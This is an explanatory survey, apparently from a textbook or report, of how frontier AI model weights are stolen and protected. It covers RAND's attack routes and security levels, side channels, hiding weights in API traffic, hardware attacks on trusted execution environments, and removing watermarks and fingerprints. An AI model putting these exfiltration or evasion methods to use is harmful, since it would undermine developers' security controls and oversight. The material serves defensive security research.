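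Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses. According to its September report, one laboratory trying to distil Claude probed its defences with over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. The defences stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory used the techniques that had worked to launch a larger campaign.

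## How weights are stolen

An attacker who steals the weights file has the model itself, rather than the approximation they would get by copying its answers, however many queries they sent. Attackers can use almost any method of breaking into an organisation, and the easiest may be to approach someone who already has access.

### What the file gives a thief

A stolen file contains every weight, so the copy behaves like the original apart from small rounding differences between machines. A distilled student only resembles its teacher, and extraction has recovered at most one layer of a commercial language model. The thief can run the stolen copy in private, with no usage limits, no monitoring and no account for the developer to ban. They can also change it, for instance by fine-tuning away its refusals. With access to the weights, they can compute gradients and use them to design inputs that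 fool the original, which the developer's customers still rely on.

RAND (2024) points out that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture to use them. It put the cost of running a leading model at less than $5 per million tokens. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights file. For example, they can read the hidden size from the shape of the last layer, while researchers without the file needed about $800 in queries to find it for one OpenAI model. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, since more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

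### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study that makes this argument, lists 38 attack vectors, or routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It groups them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI, including extraction and distillation
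- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- suppliers
- people

RAND also defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, by their "operational capacity". The table lists five routes, each from a different category, and gives RAND's estimate, in per cent, of the chance that one attacker from each class succeeds by that route.

| Attacker class | Deceiving staff to get credentials | Software flaw unknown to its maker | Bribed or willing insider | Supplier's product or service | Entering the premises |
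|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 40–60 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 |
| OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 60–80 | 20–40 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | Up to 20 |
| OC3: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Over 80 | 60–80 | 60–80 | 60–80 | 40–60 |
| OC4: 100 specialists with state resources, a year, up to $10 million | Over 80 | Over 80 | 60–80 | Over 80 | 40–60 |
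| OC5: 1,000 leading specialists with state resources, years, up to $1 billion | Over 80 | Over 80 | Over 80 | Over 80 | 60–80 |

RAND found real incidents for most of the 38 routes, though nearly all come from ordinary espionage and crime. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by sending deceptive messages to staff and talking their way past its second login check. Other attackers used four previously unknown flaws to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security software company. The group Lapsus$ reached 366 companies through Okta, which manages their logins, after entering Okta through one of its suppliers. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank's London office.

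As an example of insiders, RAND cites two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes. An insider doesn't have to know whom they are helping. A recruiter can pose as anyone and adapt the story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping will slow it down.

The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-protected laboratory should do better. "Success" means a step that directly helps the attacker towards the weights, which may not be enough to obtain them. If a theft needs three steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole attempt has only a 34 per cent chance. But a developer may face many attackers. If ten of them each have a 20 per cent chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one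 succeeds is 89 per cent.

The figures are also rough averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, most of whom commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about software flaws and stolen credentials, but much less about suppliers, insiders and physical access, so the last three columns are less reliable than the first two. RAND expected the chances for some routes, including deception and everything specific to AI, to change quickly. For example, it gave distillation a 20 to 40 per cent chance for OC3 and OC4, which looks low after the campaigns of 2026.

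Some routes matter more for weights than for other secrets. Training leaves behind checkpoints, and researchers make temporary copies that the security team may not know about. RAND estimates that OC3 attackers have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting such less secure copies of data, and that both state-level classes have a chance of over 80 per cent. AI software is another weak point, because its developers work quickly and rely on a lot of outside code. Many leading AI companies use a program called Ray to run models, and attackers have used flaws in it to compromise models and steal computing time.

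In RAND's table, nine routes have at most a 20 per cent chance of success for attackers in the three lower classes, but a higher chance for OC5 and usually for OC4. (The figure in RAND's text is eight.) The nine include an armed break-in, training a spy to apply for a job at the company, and side-channel attacks.

### Power, radio waves, timing and leftover memory

A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation that reveals secret data. A chip's power use depends partly on the numbers it is processing, and the changing currents in the chip emit electromagnetic waves that an antenna can pick up. Suppose a simple chip uses more power when a result has more 1s in binary, and an attacker wants to know whether a secret weight is 3 or 5. They submit the inputs 5 and 11 and measure the chip's power use for each.

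| Secret weight | Result for input 5 | Result for input 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 = 1111, four 1s | 33 = 100001, two 1s |
| 5 | 25 = 11001, three 1s | 55 = 110111, five 1s |

If power use falls from the first input to the second, the weight is 3; if it rises, the weight is 5. Real measurements contain noise, so the attacker has to repeat them many times. A large GPU also performs thousands of multiplications at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single weight.

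Timing usually reveals less, typically only part of the architecture, such as the model's depth, which NightVision estimates. But it needs no physical access, since any customer can time an API's answers.

Even a good side channel is too slow to copy a large model. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. The key may be enough if the attacker can also get the encrypted file. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers outside the room used $3,000 worth of equipment to recover decryption keys from a computer's electrical emissions. In another experiment, researchers identified passwords from the sound of typing picked up by a phone's microphone. An attacker could do this from outside the building with malicious software on an employee's phone.

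An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as a model can sometimes steal data from the GPU's memory. If a GPU doesn't erase its memory between programs, the next program can read what the last one left there. LeftoverLocals, a flaw of this type, became public in January 2024. RAND notes that the recovered data might include weights or a model's answers. The later GPUBreach attack, which needed the same kind of access, recovered a language model's weights.

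RAND puts the chance of a successful side-channel attack at 20 to 40 per cent for OC4 and 40 to 60 per cent for OC5. This was one of the routes its experts disagreed on most. RAND expects specialised AI chips to leak more than older hardware because the chips are fairly new.

### What thieves and leakers have taken

Weights have leaked at least twice. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and copies were circulating online by early March 2023. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that Miqu, a model that had appeared online without explanation, was a leaked version of a Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had released a quantized copy. RAND describes one of these cases as certainly, and the other as arguably, an irreversible leak of a leading model of its time. In both cases, the developer had already given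 the file to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems.

Other cases involved internal information or access to a model, rather than its weights. In 2023 an intruder took details of discussions among OpenAI's employees. The American prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned secrets about the infrastructure on which Google trains and runs its models. In April 2026, people without permission gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. They could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Meta and Mistral could not shut out people who had downloaded their models' weights.

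No intruder is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An earlier RAND study of unknown software flaws found a median of five years between an attacker discovering a flaw and anyone else discovering it. A company might not know that its weights had been stolen, or might know and prefer not to say so.

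### Know-how without a file

The OpenAI and Ding cases concerned knowledge that can help a rival build its own models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a way to select training data, a fine-tuning method or a trick for running a finished model faster.

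A terabyte of weights has to leave over a network or on a disk, where someone may notice it, but an insight may fit into a sentence. Experts at the workshop behind the report said that even attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight may also exist in code, design documents, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it, so protecting one copy does little to protect the others. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from a product's behaviour. For example, once a company sells a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, competitors know that the approach works.

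Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes through which insights can leak. Their experts rated human routes and weaknesses in staff procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, an amateur has at most a 20 per cent chance of stealing weights through bribery. The difference is plausible, because an employee who would never copy a secret file may still say too much at a conference. But the ratings come from only 20 participants, who judged each route on a yes-or-no scale that the researchers then converted to five points.

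Insights can be worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a company with a two-year lead in methods would need only

(1/2)^(24/8) = 1/8

as much computing as a rival for the same result. A thief who took the whole of that lead would save seven-eighths of the computing, although a single insight would usually provide only part of it. The advantage also shrinks as others discover the same methods independently.

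A thief can use stolen weights at once, but newer models will overtake them. Applying a stolen insight takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but it may improve every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful. A criminal group without a data centre would therefore gain more from the weights, while a well-funded rival laboratory might prefer the insight. Stealing the weights can also provide some insights, because they reveal some of the methods the model's developers used.

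## Access control and hardware protection for weights

Developers can make weights harder to steal by restricting who can access them, limiting how fast data can leave, and keeping the weights encrypted as much of the time as possible. The protection a developer needs depends on who might attack. RAND's study of the 38 routes to the weights also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, OC1 to OC5, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

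| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic encryption, multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, two independent layers of security |
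| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption during computation, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

An independent layer of protection still works after another has failed. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9 per cent for two layers, 0.8 per cent for four and less than 0.01 per cent for eight. These figures assume that the layers are independent, so several layers that one administrator can switch off count as only one.

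The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

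Every copy of the weights gives a thief another target. At SL3, the developer therefore keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do not run less secure software. It also prevents researchers from making their own copies.

RAND also suggests limiting how many people have access. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts its output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of its experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

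At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and copying the full weights also needs approval from a senior executive. A developer can enforce joint approval cryptographically by splitting the key that decrypts the weights. Suppose the key is 58. The system gives one person a random number, say 91, and the other 67, chosen so that the last two digits of the sum are 58. Neither person can work out the key alone, because every value from 0 to 99 remains equally likely. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same. Splitting the key doesn't help if one person approves whatever the other asks for, or if there is another way to reach the weights.

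### Running a model without releasing its weights

Most people who work with a model need its outputs but not its weights. At SL3, even authorised users can therefore access the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. A customer interface might accept only text and return only tokens. Researchers fine-tuning the model could use two functions, one that takes input vectors and returns the final layer's outputs, and one that takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

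An interface can leak weights even if it has no command for copying them. If it returns a single weight by its position, a user can ask for every position in turn. If it lets the user define the loss, a thief can define

L = θ₁,

and the "loss" that comes back, say 0.37, is the first weight. RAND would also let the customers' interface return logits, but the 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models showed that logits can give away most of what there is to know about the last layer.

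Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals require full access to the weights. RAND suggests doing this work on an isolated network in a room that nobody can enter or leave with an electronic device. Engineers could then run any code they liked, but the arrangement is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works even if no one notices the theft, as long as the attacker can't change the cap. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at r bits per second takes 8 × 10¹² / r seconds.

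| Maximum outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | About 285 years |

RAND's design for a research server has the lowest output rate. The server accepts any amount of code and data but can send out only about 890 bits per second, which is still several times RAND's estimate of how fast a person can read.

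A more flexible version gives each of up to 50 researchers one gigabyte of output a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND advises developers to assume that four bits per weight are enough for an attacker, and that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Under those assumptions, an attacker would need only 62.5 gigabytes from a terabyte of 16-bit weights, which 50 accounts could take in less than six weeks.

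Thieves can compress weights more than operators do, because operators need the compressed model to run efficiently, while thieves can repair the damage later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared list, then repeated the process on the remaining error. This left 1.15 bits per weight. They then rebuilt the model and trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.014 per cent of the original training data. It lost 1.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the model's abilities did not come from the retraining.

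Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, did less well. It scored 48.5 per cent when compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, compared with 34.0 for a standard compression method. Qwen's developers report about 70 for the original. The repair used only 50 million tokens, so more training might have helped. The paper suggests that thieves could compress some large models 100-fold or more, but this depends on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and nobody has shown that such a model still works. If the developer already stores the weights in four bits, compressing them to 1.15 bits makes them only about 3.5 times smaller.

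Ordinary traffic weakens the limit too. A popular service has to send its customers a great deal of data, and a thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in answers to accounts they own. In a slightly rearranged form, Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

T = M/(C × E × N × s),

where M is the size of the weights, C the compression factor, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of the data that can carry hidden content. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

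Suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts that each receive 10 megabytes of speech and images a day, and can use a tenth of that data to carry stolen weights. Stealing one terabyte of weights would take 100 days. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent per day, the thief has a 13 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 14-fold shortens the theft to about a week and raises the chance of success to 87 per cent. If each account received only 5,000 words of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, stealing even the compressed weights would take six and a half years. A service that generates video would be much easier to exploit.

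Operators can make such hiding harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends releasing outgoing messages only in reply to incoming ones, which stops a compromised server from sending data unprompted. The rule works better if the operator also monitors traffic and checks users' identities.

Operators can also lower the cap without slowing customers down by compressing answers before sending them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses better than weights. That advantage is smaller against a thief who accepts a damaged copy. The same paper proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which writes the full text for the user and sends questions to the stronger model, whose short answers use very few bits.

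RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and damaging. Both views may be right for different systems, since a research server can function with far less outgoing data than a public service.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects stored weights, because a thief who takes a disk can't read them without the key, which the developer keeps in a separate key management system. Encryption in transit protects the weights as they move between machines. But the processor needs unencrypted weights to run the model, so an ordinary server decrypts them into memory, where malicious software or a dishonest administrator can read them.

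Confidential computing protects weights in use. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and from the rest of its software. A typical sequence is:

1. The processor measures the code as it loads by computing its hash, m.
2. The protected environment creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret.
3. The processor signs a statement containing m, the public key and a random number from the developer's key server. This statement is the attestation.
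4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares m with a list of approved programs. The random number shows that the statement is new.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the environment's public key and sends it.
6. The environment recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

If an attacker modifies the program to copy the weights, even by adding one line, the measurement m changes and the server withholds the key. An intruder who controls just the operating system sees only encrypted data. But an approved program with a flaw will still pass, because attestation identifies the running code but doesn't check whether it is safe.

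RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step for protecting weights, but did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, three research projects defeated trusted execution environments by placing a device called an interposer between a server's memory and its processor. Server processors encrypt what they write to memory, but in many recent designs the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertexts of known values can recognise those values when they reappear and gradually work out secrets from the pattern.

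WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this weakness to extract the attestation key of a genuine Intel processor with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from largely the same group, extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory and to both Intel and AMD systems, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Battering RAM, led by researchers at KU Leuven, used a $50 interposer that behaves normally while the computer starts up and later redirects memory accesses, which lets the attacker bypass protections on both companies' processors.

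Someone has to open a server to install the interposer, and the attacker also needs control of the server's system software. This rules out most remote hackers but not a dishonest cloud provider, a bribed technician or a state agency that intercepts a delivery. With an attestation key from any genuine processor, even one the developer doesn't own, an attacker can certify an unprotected computer as a protected one. A key server that accepts any genuine processor will then send that computer the key to the weights. TEE.fail also showed that forged attestations can undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. A developer can reduce the risk of forged attestations by accepting only processors whose identities it recorded when it installed them.

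Intel and AMD responded that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It adds that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted environment in the server's main processor, so breaking that environment can also expose the GPU.

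Current hardware also doesn't prevent composition attacks, in which a compromised server combines approved operations to leak data. For example, one approved operation might copy weights into the area reserved for answers, and another might send that area's contents to the user. The chip could block this by accepting only approved sequences of operations. Alternatively, the developer could merge small operations into larger ones and check that no combination of the larger ones leaks data.

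### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, published the first version of the standard in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at leading AI companies. The group wants these companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chips. It focuses mainly on laboratories whose models can do most AI research themselves, because states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such models.

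The design isolates the whole network used to develop these models from the internet. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested code with a valid signature, and has hardware that limits how much data can leave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They work in the wider isolated network, where models can also run their own experiments in confined environments.

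The standard also requires:

- windowless rooms without wireless devices, and double doors that keep anyone from following an authorised person inside
- at least two people with the highest clearance in a room at all times
- new background checks on those people every 13 months
- shielding on the racks inside enclaves that cuts radio emissions to a ten-billionth of their power
- two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites
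- chips that encrypt the data they exchange and can deny the host computer access to their memory
- screening of all outside data for poison and other attacks on models

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, that nobody can reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, and that suitable chips may not arrive in time. Their draft doesn't specify how low the cap on outgoing data should be, and they are unsure whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings.

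The draft doesn't estimate how much these measures would slow research, but some drawbacks are clear. Enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly, and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They suggest, speculatively, that the sites could exchange their updates by disk once a day. A training run that now combines updates every few seconds would need quite different methods to do this.

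A model on this network also can't serve the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once the most valuable use of a model is research inside the company, but a developer that depends on selling access would lose a great deal. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) asked whether a developer could keep running a model for users at all under SL5. She also warned that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

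### What developers commit to and how far they have got

Developers usually tie stronger security to what a model can do. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* gives the example of a model that helps unskilled people carry out cyberattacks. Many policies would require better information security for such a model, and a model able to automate AI research might require even more.

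Anthropic applied its ASL-3 security measures, the third level in its policy at the time, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which software staff can run, and limits on outgoing data. The measures were meant to stop criminals and other sophisticated attackers outside government. Anthropic did not promise protection against the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Because SL3 covers insiders, ASL-3 appears to cover somewhat less, although its limits on outgoing data resemble measures that RAND introduces at SL3 and SL4.

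In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories had almost finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and that some were well below the rest. She called this a personal estimate, since no laboratory states its level publicly. It fits what Anthropic announced the same month, but neither is an audit, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

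No one claims that a commercial laboratory has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice falls short of it and expects AI research to be automated before SL5 is in place. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop secure hardware, software and facilities, along with better staff vetting. If such a programme is necessary, competition between developers is unlikely to produce SL5 on its own, because the first to adopt it would slow down while its rivals kept working at full speed.

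### Legal duties

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Developers can sign the accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Those who sign commit to stating which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code's measures include encryption, hardened interfaces and a register of every place that holds the weights. Developers who don't sign must meet the Act's requirement in some other way.

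California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by following a modest plan. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

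From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

### Weights that are already public

None of these controls protects published weights. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them, because anyone can download another. The European code likewise ends its security commitment for a model once the weights are available for download, and it exempts models less capable than one already public. A developer can still protect unreleased versions and sign the public files.

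## Watermarks and fingerprints as evidence of copying

A developer who suspects a rival of copying its model has to prove that the rival either started from the developer's weights or trained on answers from the developer's model. Models trained independently can also resemble each other, because their makers often use similar architectures and much of the same public text.

Evidence of copying may be a watermark, which the developer puts into the model or its outputs before anyone copies it, or a fingerprint, a property the model has anyway. Some tests require the suspect model's weights, so they work only if the rival has published them or a court orders it to hand them over. Others need only outputs, so they also work on a model behind an API.

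Most of these tests produce a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the rival had worked independently.

### A string of bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. The owner creates a secret table X of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight wᵢ (strictly, an average over the layer's filters) by the matching number in row j and adds up the products:

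b_j = 1 if Σᵢ X_ji wᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Any network will give some string of bits when read this way. To make it give a chosen string, the owner adds a term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λL_mark, with L_mark = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)],

where b_j is now the bit the owner wants, y_j = σ(Σᵢ X_ji wᵢ), and λ sets the strength of the mark.

Suppose the layer has three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the row for the first bit is (1, 2, −1). The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, which reads as 0, but the owner wants a 1. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the extra term changes the weights to 0.257, 0.015 and 0.243. The sum is now 0.044, which reads as 1.

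A large network has many sets of weights that do its task about equally well, so training can usually find one that also encodes the watermark's bits. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits during training, and the classifier's error rate was 7.97 per cent, compared with 8.04 per cent without the watermark. Adjusting the weights after training worked much less well, with the error rate rising to 10.57 per cent by the time every bit was correct.

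An independent network should match each bit of the watermark half the time, so it would match all 256 with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. The marked network still matched every bit after fine-tuning, and also after pruning had set 65 per cent of the layer's weights to zero. With 80 per cent pruned, two bits were wrong.

Embedding a second 256-bit mark in the same layer did more damage, flipping 30.9 per cent of the original bits in the worst of three layers. About 177 bits would still be correct, compared with 128 expected by chance and a standard deviation of 8, so the owner would still have strong evidence. A thief could also reorder the neurons that feed the marked layer. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but scrambles the sums used to read the mark, although an owner with the original weights might be able to work out the new order.

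### Secret inputs with arbitrary answers

An owner who can't read a suspect model's weights can use a backdoor as a watermark. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". They trained classifiers on these images along with the normal data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the marked models gave the assigned label for all 100 images, and an unmarked model did for 7. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

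A copy may lose part of the mark, so the owner needs to know how many matches are enough. Suppose a suspect model with ten classes gives the secret label for 40 of 100 inputs. An independent model would match each with a probability of 0.1, or 10 in total on average. The probability of at least 40 matches is

P(X ≥ 40) = Σ_{k=40}^{100} C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^{100−k} ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 100. That is about one in 340 trillion.

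The formula assumes that a match on one input doesn't make a match on another more likely. This holds if the owner draws each label separately at random, without reference to the suspect model. Suppose instead that the owner makes ten nearly identical versions of each of ten pictures and gives all the versions of a picture the same label. An independent model will probably treat the versions alike, so 40 matches may amount to only four chance matches out of ten, which happens about 1.3 per cent of the time.

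The owner also has to account for the number of suspect models it tests. If it tests 1,000 models and reports only the best match, it should multiply that match's p-value by 1,000. The result here would still be overwhelming evidence, but a p-value of 0.001 would rise to 1, which is no evidence of copying.

### Removing a mark

Adi and colleagues tried to remove their marks with four kinds of fine-tuning, using as much data and as many epochs as the original training. Marks present from the start of training largely survived, but those added to a finished model were weaker, particularly on CIFAR-100, where resetting the last layer and then retraining every layer greatly reduced the number of matches.

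Later tests were less favourable to owners. In 2021 Nils Lukas and colleagues systematically attacked published watermarks for image classifiers and concluded that none of them was robust in practice. Thieves can also try to remove watermarks with tools that defenders developed for removing backdoors. One such tool, trigger reconstruction, may not work on the abstract images because they have no pattern in common.

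Merging, which averages the weights of several models, can also weaken a mark. An owner might give each customer a copy with a different bit string to find out who leaked the model. If two customers average their copies, the sums should keep their sign for bits on which the strings agree. Where the strings differ, the sums partly cancel, and the owner may no longer be able to tell whose copy it was.

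Distillation removes a weight watermark if the student starts from other weights. A trigger-set watermark usually disappears too, because the student learns only from the teacher's answers to the copier's prompts, which are unlikely to include the secret inputs.

### Matching neurons

Because an owner can't mark a model that is already in circulation, researchers have also looked for signs of copying in unmarked weights. Comparing two files number by number isn't reliable, since a thief can rewrite the weights without changing what the model does. In attention, for example, the model multiplies two sets of weighted values together. If one weight is 2 and the other is 3, doubling the first and halving the second gives 4 and 1.5, but their product is still 6. Boyi Zeng and colleagues' HuRef fingerprint therefore compares products of weight tables. REEF compares the activations that two models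 produce for the same texts, using a similarity measure that rotating the activations doesn't change.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes changes to the weights that evade HuRef. The paper's basic test relies on the fact that neurons within a layer have no natural order. Developers start from random weights and normally train all the neurons in a layer by the same rule, so neuron 5 in one model is no more likely to resemble neuron 5 in an independent model than any other neuron in that layer. Fine-tuning changes the neurons but not their order.

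The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then checks how closely the paired neurons' positions agree. An independent model would put four neurons in the same order by chance once in 24 times, and ten neurons once in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the test combines the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used to train the original Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

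The models' outputs were much less reliable evidence of copying. Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer, by a standard measure, to those of the first Llama model, which was trained independently, than to those of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2.

A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a stronger version. It uses the layers in which each neuron multiplies two results, and matches the two models' neurons once by the first result and once by the second. If one model derives from the other, both matchings should recover the same shuffled order. If the models are independent, the matchings should be unrelated.

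The stronger test also found all 69 related pairs, and it works on models with different architectures. It identified which Llama 3.1 8B layers Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It still detected the relationship after the researchers had replaced any one of a model's 32 layers with a wider one trained from scratch. Its p-values aren't mathematically exact, but for the 141 independent pairs they were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be.

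Both tests check only whether two models' initial weights had a common origin. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student with its own random starting weights as independent, even if it learned everything from the other model's answers. The tests also can't show which model was copied from the other, since two related models may both come from a third.

### The order of the training data

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for traces of the original training run in the suspect model's outputs. (A palimpsest is a parchment scraped and written on again.) A language model memorizes later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the owner shuffled the training data, only a model derived from that run should predict the later examples better than the earlier ones.

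The owner takes a sample of training examples, measures the probability that the suspect gives to each, and calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in training. Both go in as ranks. Suppose four examples, in training order, have probability ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8,

where d is the difference between an example's two ranks. But 4 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so four examples prove nothing. In real models, the correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero, with a p-value below 10⁻²³.

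Some texts are easier to predict than others, regardless of what a model was trained on. Dividing a model's probabilities by those from an independent reference model removes much of this variation, and doing so cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

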